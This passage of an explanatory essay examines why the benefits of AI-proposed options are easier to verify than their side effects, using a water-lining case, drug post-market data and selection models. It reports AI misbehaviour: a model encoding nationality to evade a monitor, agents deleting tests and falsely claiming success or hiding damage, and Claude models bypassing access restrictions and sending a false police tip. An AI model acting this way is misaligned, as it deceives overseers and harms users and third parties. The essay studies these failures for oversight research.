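# Unfamiliar options proposed by AI: benefits that can be checked and side effects that cannot

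## Background: approving options that a machine has found

AI systems now propose many things for people to approve, such as a change to a program, a candidate drug or a repair plan for a water network. An *option* is whatever the AI proposes, whether an action, a plan, a design or a product. The *overseer* is the person, group or trusted system that decides whether an option goes ahead. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the usual safeguard in software frameworks for AI agents is a gate that pauses a risky action until a person accepts or rejects it.

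Approving an AI agent's actions is hard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver has to judge each step as an expert would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind. People tire of this and start approving actions without checking them properly. They also disagree about what counts as risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

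An AI can search far more options than a person can, and it may propose one that no person would have thought of. An overseer can often confirm that the option does what was requested, but even a rested and careful one will find it much harder to work out what else it does.

### Arthur and Hugh

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a simple model of an AI guided by human approval. The AI, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an *approval-directed agent*. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action best achieves its own objective, even if Hugh would have vetoed it.

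In the version that Christiano describes in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Hugh reviews a small fraction of actions before they happen, and the rest go ahead without him. Since Hugh might review any action, Arthur picks each one as if Hugh will review it.

The main appeal of such a system is how it fails. Someone who builds a goal-directed agent has to get the goal right, because a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh is lazy and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh can notice and fix it. Christiano made the same point in a post on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment. He argued that even a vague model of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed, so a system that starts out roughly right will ask questions, avoid manipulation and improve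 from there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that the AI might instead learn that people approve of whatever maximises some utility function, get the function slightly wrong, and do something irreversible as a result. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that the question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that.

### What Hugh cannot foresee

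Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's decisions can be no better than those of the weaker judge, because Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good.

The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, judged that an agent trained on human approval would find such a move difficult or impossible to reach, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They also pointed out that Move 37 was safe to admire afterwards because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. Where the measure of success has gaps, a baffling strategy may be a discovery or a bad strategy that happens to score well,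 and people cannot always tell which.

Arthur could be worth more than Hugh mainly because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Hugh might come up with a dozen ideas in an afternoon, while Arthur can go through a million and present the one that Hugh, on inspection, would like best. Hugh can make each judgment himself, even though he could not do the search. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who faces a strong chess program and cannot hold all its possible moves in mind or predict sharply what it will do.

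Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned approval into a training method. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. Under their method the agent in situation $s$ picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. What actually happens later does not enter the sum. The agent therefore gains nothing from a long strategy whose payoff the overseer cannot see coming.

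They also proved a result about exceeding the overseer. Suppose $r^A$ is the value that an expert would achieve after the action if the expert took over from there. An agent that maximises the sum then does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. The proof uses a standard argument that choosing the best available action at each step, assuming the expert handles the rest, is at least as good as the expert's own choice. But the theorem assumes that the estimates are correct and covers only what the reward measures, so it does not rule out harms that the reward omits or that the expert fails to foresee.

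In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one on the basis of its own rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and received almost no penalties. Under the approval method, its score was about the best possible without using nationality, and its decisions did not depend on nationality. The model signalled nationality again when the researchers based approval on the decision that followed from each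 rewrite, instead of on whether the rewrite looked good in advance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a related result in a small grid world and begins to test approval signals that a model has learned.

Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?*, on Arbital, answers the objection that an approval-directed AI can never do better than its overseer's judgment. It proposes that Hugh, the overseer, judge Arthur's proposals together with another approval-directed AI, so that only the pair has to be smart enough to evaluate them. Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai later argued over whether the overseer must also understand why an option works.

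Arthur passes over an action whose good results Hugh cannot foresee, because Hugh gives it no credit for them. This is reassuring, but Hugh also doesn't mark an action down for bad results he cannot foresee, so Arthur may well take it.

### A lining for the water pipes

Suppose a city asks an AI for a cheaper way to stop its water pipes corroding. The AI returns two options. Option A adjusts the dose of phosphate, which the city already adds to the water because it forms a protective film inside the pipes. Option B is a new polymer lining. In a month of tests, the lining cuts corrosion far more than Option A does, but nobody knows what it will shed into the water over ten years.

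The fall in corrosion is a *checkable benefit*, a gain named in advance that the overseer can measure or test before approving the option. A *side effect* is a change that an option causes but that was not part of the request. Side effects can be welcome. The lining might also make the pipes smoother, for example, and so save on pumping. But in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expected side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb conditions that people have already arranged to suit themselves. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could damage many other things, and listing them all may not be feasible.

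A *hidden cost* is a harmful side effect that the overseer has not noticed when approving the option, so whether a cost is hidden depends on who approves the option and when. Phosphate from Option A runs off through the drains and can feed algae in rivers, but a water department that has dosed phosphate for decades knows this and can weigh it. Whatever Option B sheds would be fully hidden. It also would not interfere with the task, since the lining could leach for years and still stop corrosion. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that side effects that don't interfere with the assigned task are typically difficult to identify at the design stage.

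The example is hypothetical, but something similar has happened without AI. In 1968, a vinyl lining for water pipes came into use in New England in response to complaints about taste and odour (Aschengrau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2018, *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects*). *Risk of breast cancer following exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water* traces the complaints to naturally acidic water corroding the pipes. The vinyl was applied in a slurry with tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and the pipes were dried for 48 hours before shipping, on the assumption that most of the solvent would evaporate before installation.

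Large amounts of the solvent stayed in the lining. Nobody found this out until 1980, and Massachusetts and Rhode Island eventually counted about 750 miles of the pipe in about 100 cities and towns. Massachusetts samples from places where the water moved slowly contained 1,600 to 7,750 micrograms of solvent per litre; the limit is now 5. Aschengrau and colleagues estimated that mothers with high exposure early in pregnancy had 3.8 times the odds of having a child with a cleft lip, though the range of uncertainty was wide (1.2 to 12.3). They also found roughly doubled odds of spina bifida, but the numbers were small enough that chance could explain it. This one case doesn't show how often new linings go wrong, but it does show that a side effect can stay hidden for more than a decade, even in something as closely watched as drinking water.

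### New to whom?

An *unfamiliar option* is unlike any whose results the overseer knows from experience. Option B is unfamiliar in this sense, unlike Option A. The word "new" is ambiguous, and three of its meanings matter here.

An option can be new to this overseer or new to the world. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar line for creativity, between ideas new to the person who has them and ideas new in all of human history. *Creative Priming* (2026) applies her distinction to language models and remarks that novelty means little until someone specifies "novel to whom?" Boden's reference point is whoever produces the idea, while oversight needs a second one, the person who has to approve it. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) treats newness to the world as a special case of newness to the agent. Likewise, anything new to the world is new to the overseer, but what is new to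 the overseer is often not new to the world. The lining might be unknown to this city and thirty years old in another country, in which case someone should ask there how it has performed. If it is new to the world, no one has a ten-year record to consult.

An option can also be unlike the AI's training data, which affects how far to trust the AI's predictions about it. Amodei and colleagues call this problem *distributional shift*. A system can make bad decisions, often silently, when its inputs differ from those it learned on, as when a robot applies habits learned from cleaning an office to a factory floor. An option can be unfamiliar in this sense without being unfamiliar in the other two, and vice versa. If the city's water has an odd chemistry that appears in no dataset, the AI's forecast for even the conventional Option A could be unreliable, although the plant's engineers have handled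 that water all their working lives.

Research on machine creativity often measures newness differently, by how far an output departs from what the model would most probably have produced. *CreativeBench* (2026) takes this approach, partly because it is so hard to establish that a language model's output is new to all of humanity. *Creative Priming* suggests that the gap between new to the model and new to humanity is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written. That may be true, but it does not help the overseer, who has not read all of that writing.

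### Whether the AI knows

Option B can carry a hidden cost in two ways. In the *innocent case*, neither the overseer nor the AI predicts the cost. In the *knowing case*, the AI predicts it but the overseer does not.

Side effects can occur without bad intentions or badly chosen goals. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users did want the cars to avoid hitting things, but the software didn't account for the fact that a bird will move if a car edges towards it. Engineers later added this information.

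*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives an example in which the AI knows about the side effect. A chief executive with no technical training supervises a coding agent, which proposes to restructure the login system. The agent inspects the code and finds that the change will expose a dormant bug and cause occasional login failures under heavy use. The executive, who cannot inspect the code, sees only a reasonable-sounding proposal.

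An AI can leave out a side effect without malice. If it has to maximise corrosion resistance per dollar, it may have no reason to mention leaching. Approval-direction can make this worse, since an agent that wants high ratings gains by leaving out whatever would lower them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method leaves the agent an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. Christiano raised the same worry on Arbital, where he wrote that the top-rated action might be one optimised for Hugh, the human rater, to misunderstand. He thought the danger manageable because Hugh rates actions instead of distant outcomes and can have other AI systems of similar ability look for objections.

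Whether or not the AI knows about the leaching, the overseer sees a good corrosion figure and no mention of leaching. The two cases call for different responses, though. If the AI knows, questioning it or using a second AI might reveal the problem. If it doesn't, questioning it is useless, and the overseer has to rely on tests, on waiting to see what happens, or on some general precaution such as an impact measure, which penalizes an option for how much it changes the world. Many real cases will fall in between. An AI might put the chance of serious leaching at 5% and not mention it, even though that could be enough to change the city's mind.

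Before it chooses, the city therefore has to settle whether Option B is more likely than Option A to have hidden harms because it is unfamiliar. It also has to settle what an overseer should do when an option's benefit is clear but nobody can check its side effects.

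## Why benefits are easier to check than side effects

When the city asks for less corrosion, it also decides what to test. Water engineers can weigh strips of metal, hang them in the pipes for a month and weigh them again. They know where to look, how long to wait and what result would count as success. They know none of this for side effects. The lining might change the taste of the water, feed bacteria, react with chlorine, make burst pipes harder to repair or slowly poison someone, and nobody can list all the other possibilities.

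Write $o$ for an option. The benefit question is about one quantity $B$ and one threshold $b$:

$$B(o) \ge b$$

The side-effect question covers everything that people care about and didn't mention. Let $H_i(o)$ be the harm that the option does to item $i$ on that list, and $h_i$ the most harm of that kind that anyone would accept. The overseer then needs

$$H_i(o) \le h_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

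One good measurement is enough to check the benefit, but a test for one side effect doesn't rule out others. A taste test, for example, shows only whether the lining affects taste. An overseer who has run a hundred such tests still can't be sure the lining is safe, because nobody has a full list of the possible side effects $i$.

Overseers work from a checklist, and most of its items come from past failures. A water department tests for lead because lead pipes poisoned people, and it monitors phosphate in rivers because phosphate fed algae. The checklist suits Option A, the phosphate dose, because it draws on experience with similar options. It may omit the side effects of a new polymer. Perhaps the New England water departments would have caught the solvent in their vinyl-lined pipes sooner if an earlier pipe had leached solvent.

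Tests of AI systems have the same limit. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

Whoever makes a request can ask for a measurable benefit, but can't choose the side effects. Some benefits are still hard to check. If the city had asked for a healthier population in 2060, a month of tests couldn't have shown whether it would get one. The overseer also has to do the measuring, because an AI's own report of success isn't a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentations of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that the tests were converted. Counting the tests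 could have exposed the deletion, but nobody can do the same count for side effects.

### Why a clean trial can miss rare harm

Even a harm that is on the checklist can escape a trial if it is rare. Suppose an option harms each person with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a trial of $n$ people contains no case at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

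$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no harm appears among $n$ people, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about $3/n$.

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases of harm, the bound is therefore about 1 in 333, so the trial cannot exclude a harm that affects 1 person in 500. A trial of that size would find no cases of such a harm about one time in seven, and the harm would affect 2,000 people if a million used the product.

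| True rate of harm | Chance that a trial of 1,000 has no case | People needed to exclude it at 95% | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 13.5% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 10 |

Benefits are seldom so rare that they are hard to detect, because an option that helped only 1 person in 10,000 would not be worth proposing. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of patients and a placebo helps 40%. A trial with about 100 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A trial of that size can be far too small to detect a rare side effect.

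The rule of three is optimistic because it assumes that a single case would stand out, as a very unusual disease might. Many harms look like problems that people would have had anyway. Suppose a product causes one extra heart attack for every 500 people who use it, in a population where 1 person in 100 would have had one without it. A trial would need roughly 43,000 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase.

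Harm can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many rare side effects. If a product has twenty different side effects, each injuring 1 user in 10,000, together they injure about 1 user in 500. A trial of 1,000 people would produce about two injuries, probably of different kinds, and a reasonable doctor might attribute both to chance.

A trial can also miss harm that comes too late or is spread too thinly. A month of tests on the lining can't show what it sheds in its eighth year. If it gave cancer to 1 in 10,000 residents in a city of a million, 100 people would get cancer because of it. At American rates, roughly 400,000 of the city's residents would get cancer at some point anyway, and chance alone moves that total by several hundred, so no doctor in the city would notice the extra 100 cases.

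Some harms appear only under a combination of conditions. The lining may be harmless in cold water and harmless with chlorine, yet break down in warm water with a lot of chlorine. An engineer who lists 50 conditions that might matter needs 50 tests to check them one at a time, 1,225 to cover every pair and 19,600 to cover every set of three. But the engineer needs to measure the corrosion figure only under the conditions in which the city will use the pipe.

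### What happened to medicines after approval

We can see how often this matters with medicines, because regulators require evidence of benefit before approval and then record the harms that turn up. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted a safety event when a medicine left the market for safety reasons, or when the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or issued a safety communication.

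The researchers found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the medicines, or 32%. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the research. Trials that small and short are unlikely to detect harms that are rare or take years to develop.

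A third is a lot, but only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The benefits of almost all these medicines evidently still seemed worth having once the harms were known, and doctors changed how they used the drugs. The one-third figure may include some false alarms, and it presumably leaves out harms that nobody has discovered yet.

Less evidence at approval seems to go with more safety problems later. Medicines given accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold on preliminary evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of safety events, and those approved close to the regulator's deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Perhaps the drugs reviewed quickly had unusually clear data.

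Earlier approvals show a similar pattern under a narrower definition. Of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 56 (10.2%) later gained a boxed warning or left the market. Many had been on sale for only a few years when the count ended. After adjustment for that, the estimated chance of either outcome over 25 years was 20%. Half of the withdrawals came within two years, but it took seven years for half of the major label changes and withdrawals to occur.

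A more recent figure is much higher, but it covers a wider range of safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of those actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six of the drugs gained a boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

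None of these studies shows whether the benefits held up better than the safety record did. Data from Korea, which has required follow-up studies of drugs already on sale, come closer to a direct comparison. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 such studies, 22 of which measured effectiveness. Effectiveness in ordinary use was not seriously out of line with the original trials in any of the 22. However, suspected reactions missing from the label did turn up, in 0.1% of patients in some studies and in 12% in one study of a drug for gut disease.

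This fits the asymmetry but is weak evidence for it. The Korean studies had no comparison groups, so the drugs may not have caused some of the suspected reactions, and the new reactions generally did not change the conclusion about a drug's safety. Regulators also reject drugs that don't work, so approved drugs should look effective. But regulators can do this because they know what benefit to look for, so this selection is itself part of the asymmetry.

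### When an agent finishes the task and breaks something else

AI agents that operate computers produce the same problem within minutes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to people's files. They examined the impact of 207 reports in which the harm had happened or someone had demonstrated an attack. In 42% of the 207, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files, or secrets such as passwords and keys. One agent, trying to fix a missing header file, removed the entire set of programming tools.

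Agents often missed the damage. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in another 11%. Users did better, with 83% noticing at once, 10% only later and 8% never. These figures probably overstate how often users notice, because people don't report a loss they haven't discovered. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved an agent quietly leaking a password or key to an attacker.

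Zhong and colleagues attribute much of this to what the approver sees. An approval prompt shows a command, which can be a poor guide to its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside that script. A build command can do exactly what the user wanted and also run a malicious add-on that reads the user's login keys. Filters have the same limitation, since one that blocks the usual delete command will not stop an agent that deletes the file through Python.

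The reports can't show how often agents cause such damage, since nobody counted the sessions that went well, but a controlled experiment can. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email, shopping and the payment service Venmo. For every run, they used the task's original test to check whether the agent had succeeded, and a second grader, part of what they call BACKDROP, to look for seven kinds of failure in the final state of the world and the log of the agent's actions.

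In one task, the agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers and then email them. The researchers arranged for the first payment, to a coworker called Alex, to go through but return an error. On one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the payment history, saw that Alex had the money, and moved on to the other seven. On another attempt, it sent the payments again, starting with Alex. Alex got $400, the account ran out of money, and the agent charged the last payment to the user's card.

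Both attempts passed all eleven checks in the task's test. Whoever wrote the test had not considered that someone might be paid twice. It checked who had received money and whether each payment was $200, so a second $200 payment to Alex passed.

Lia and Roy Dipta also planted hazards in the simulated world: a message from someone with no authority to change the task, misleading text in a record, a request to act in an app that the task didn't need, and an ambiguous error like the one above. Collateral damage, meaning an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task, occurred in 1.5% of runs without hazards and 20% of runs with all the hazards that fitted the task. More capable models were not safer. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the tasks without hazards, but it caused collateral damage in a third of its runs with them. The stronger models read more of the messages that contained the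 hazards, which is probably part of the reason.

The researchers planted the hazards, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. The clean-world figure of 1.5% may be too low, because real inboxes contain misleading messages. The experiment also gives some evidence on harms that occur only when hazards are combined. Of the failures that the grader flagged when the hazards were present together, 18.9% did not appear in the matching runs with one hazard at a time. Lia and Roy Dipta treat this figure as an upper bound.

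The second grader improves on the first, but it is still a checklist. It caught the double payment because someone had thought to look for repeated actions. A harm outside its seven categories would pass both graders.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on whether they completed tasks on Microsoft's cloud platform. It mentions separately that GPT-5 irreversibly deleted a virtual machine belonging to the experiment by mistake. Sometimes the effects fall on people who have no part in the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on other organisations' websites, including some run by US government agencies.

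Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic says that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact, but a score for the assigned task does not measure side effects such as a false tip to police.

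### What a proof checker can settle

For some work, side effects that can't be checked are almost no concern. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. They differ only in that the determinant subtracts some terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. The theorem is that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

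Both proofs came with a version written for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally demand (Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The length of a proof hardly affects whether Lean can check it. AI models also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that month. That proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need about 200 days to finish it.

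A proof can be checked even if no one understands it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a large batch of results OpenAI published in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human yet understood it. The mathematicians had asked whether a statement was true, and an ugly proof establishes that as well as an elegant one. The method therefore cannot spoil the result the way a solvent can spoil a water pipe.

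VP ≠ VNP is also a claim about an endless list, because it rules out every small recipe for the permanent, including those nobody has written down. It can still be checked because mathematicians have defined exactly what counts as a recipe, so a finite argument can cover all of them. "No harm to anyone in the city" also covers an endless list, but there is no such definition of harm, or of everything that might happen to a pipe.

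The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out that Lean verified every step in the 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof but could not verify that the formal theorem is the one the mathematicians meant. Lean would not catch a missing condition or an altered definition, so people still have to check the statement and the definitions behind it, which is much less work than checking the proof. Lean also checks only whether a theorem is true, not what people might do with it, so it would accept a proof that showed how to break a widely used cipher as readily as any other.

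Other tasks come close to this when the requester can state everything that matters. For example, if someone asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will qualify. If they also require the output to contain the same items as the input, a proof can cover every possible list, while a test would cover only a sample. The proof still doesn't cover the program's running time or memory use unless the request includes them.

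Side effects are also easier to check when the work can affect only a place that the overseer can inspect completely. A sorting program that can only return a list cannot delete anyone's photographs. For agents that need to change files, Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that records every change and holds it back until the user accepts it. When agents could see that record, they found and undid hidden destructive changes in 8 of 11 test tasks. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. A complete record limits the search to changes the agent actually made, but someone still has to recognise which ones are harmful.

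Side effects are also harder to check when they appear late. A comparison made a second after a file is deleted will show that it is gone. But a polymer lining in contact with a city's drinking water may start to leach in its eighth year, which no immediate comparison could show. Even if the AI supplied a flawless, machine-checked proof that the polymer resists corrosion under a stated model of the city's water, the city would still not know what the lining might release into that water.

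## What a wide search does to costs that nobody scores

Option B, the polymer lining, scored best on corrosion resistance among the many designs the AI considered, but nobody scored the designs on what they might shed into the water. If linings that resist corrosion better also tend to shed more, a wider search will find a lining that resists corrosion better but is also more likely to poison someone. If the two are unrelated, a wider search doesn't increase that risk.

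A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each candidate has a visible benefit $B$ and a hidden cost $C$, both in dollars. Across the candidates both follow bell curves, with means $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$, standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_C$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. If $B$ and $C$ are jointly normal, the usual assumption for two correlated bell curves, the average hidden cost of candidates with a given benefit follows a straight line:

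$$E[C \mid B] = \mu_C + \rho\,\sigma_C\,\frac{B-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

The AI looks at $n$ independent candidates and returns the one with the largest $B$. Let $m(n)$ be the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's benefit is then, on average, $m(n)$ standard deviations above the mean. Putting that into the straight line gives the winner's expected hidden cost, and subtracting it from the benefit gives the expected net value:

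$$E[C_{\text{win}}] = \mu_C + \rho\,\sigma_C\,m(n)$$

$$E[B_{\text{win}} - C_{\text{win}}] = \mu_B - \mu_C + (\sigma_B - \rho\,\sigma_C)\,m(n)$$

The table compares a small spread of hidden costs with a large one, assuming $\sigma_B$ = \$1 million and $\rho$ = 0.3. Each amount is the average difference, in millions of dollars, between the winner and a candidate picked at random.

| Candidates | $m(n)$ | Visible benefit | Hidden cost if $\sigma_C$ = \$1m | Net value | Hidden cost if $\sigma_C$ = \$5m | Net value |
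|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +1.54 | +0.46 | +1.08 | +2.31 | −0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +3.24 | +0.97 | +2.27 | +4.86 | −1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | +4.86 | +1.46 | +3.40 | +7.29 | −2.43 |

When $\sigma_C$ is \$1 million, the extra hidden cost triples as the search widens from ten candidates to a million, but the city is still better off with the wide search because the benefit grows faster. When $\sigma_C$ is \$5 million, every widening of the search makes the city worse off, and it would do better to choose a lining at random. The overseer sees the same visible benefits in both cases.

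Net value falls as the search widens whenever $\rho\sigma_C$ exceeds $\sigma_B$. If hidden costs vary five times as much as benefits, this happens at any correlation above 0.2. If $\rho$ = 0, searching adds no hidden cost, though the winner still has as much hidden cost as an average candidate. If $\rho$ is negative, searching for benefit reduces hidden cost. For example, a lining that bonds tightly to the pipe might both resist corrosion better and shed less.

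A correlation of 0.3 is easy to miss. Benefit would explain only 9% of the variation in hidden cost, and a researcher would need about 85 options whose hidden costs had all been discovered to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Meanwhile, $n$ is probably rising. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) uses a similar best-of-many model for researchers who try many versions of a method and report the best result. It notes that AI reduces the resources each attempt takes, which encourages more attempts.

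### The optimizer's curse

The model assumes that the overseer measures benefit exactly. If the estimates are noisy, the winner is often a candidate whose benefit was overestimated. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

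The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If those values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper put the disappointment at 0.22 because of a simulation error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. If true benefits vary as much as the errors do, the right adjustment halves each estimate's distance from the average. Their paper and another from the following year, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions, both use hierarchical Bayesian models, which can estimate the right strength of adjustment from the whole set of options.

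This corrects an inflated corrosion figure, but it can't correct a hidden cost, because nobody has an estimate to adjust. Even an overseer who somehow knew $\rho$ and $\sigma_C$ would often choose the same lining, because each extra dollar of benefit raises the expected hidden cost by the same amount for every candidate. As long as that amount is less than a dollar, the ranking stays the same. The city could use these values to decide whether to buy the winner or how widely to search, but not which candidate to prefer. The ranking would change only if some kinds of candidate deserved a bigger discount than others.

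### Why the winner is usually unfamiliar

The benefits of unfamiliar options may vary more than those of familiar ones. Suppose each candidate has a 90% chance of being familiar and a 10% chance of being unfamiliar. Both groups have the same average benefit, but the standard deviation is \$1 million for familiar candidates and \$2 million for unfamiliar ones. The smaller spread among familiar candidates seems plausible because engineers have already dropped the worst familiar designs and have had time to find the best.

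| Candidates searched | Chance that the winner is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% |

Among 1,000 candidates, about 900 are familiar, and the best of those is about \$3.2 million above average. The best of the 100 or so unfamiliar ones is about \$5 million above average, because their bell curve is twice as wide. In this model, the AI returns unfamiliar options because extreme results come mostly from the group with the wider spread, not because it is set to prefer novelty. Even if unfamiliar candidates were \$1 million worse on average, one of them would still be the best of the 1,000 about 81% of the time.

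Something like this happens with language models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model write up to 512 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to score quality, picked the best. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a wider search picks more unusual answers, unlike those the scoring model was trained on. When they subtracted a penalty for unusual answers, accuracy on the mathematics problems was still 81.1% at 512. This supports the mixed-pool story, but the scoring failed on the benefit itself, which anyone could have checked against the answer key.

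The mixed pool also shows that choosing the option with the highest benefit can raise hidden cost even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose unfamiliar options carry \$2 million more hidden cost on average than familiar ones, and that hidden cost is unrelated to benefit within each group. Since both groups have the same average benefit, the correlation across the whole pool is zero. But a candidate picked at random carries an average of \$0.2 million in extra hidden cost, while the winner among 1,000 carries \$1.97 million. The straight-line formula would predict no increase, because it assumes a single bell-shaped pool. Whether unfamiliar options do carry more hidden cost is an empirical question that this arithmetic can't settle.

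### When benefits and hidden costs compete

Benefit and hidden cost could also be correlated because they draw on the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. A person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so a state is possible only if $R(s) \le 0$, where $R$ also rises with every attribute. The person gives a robot a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes that score.

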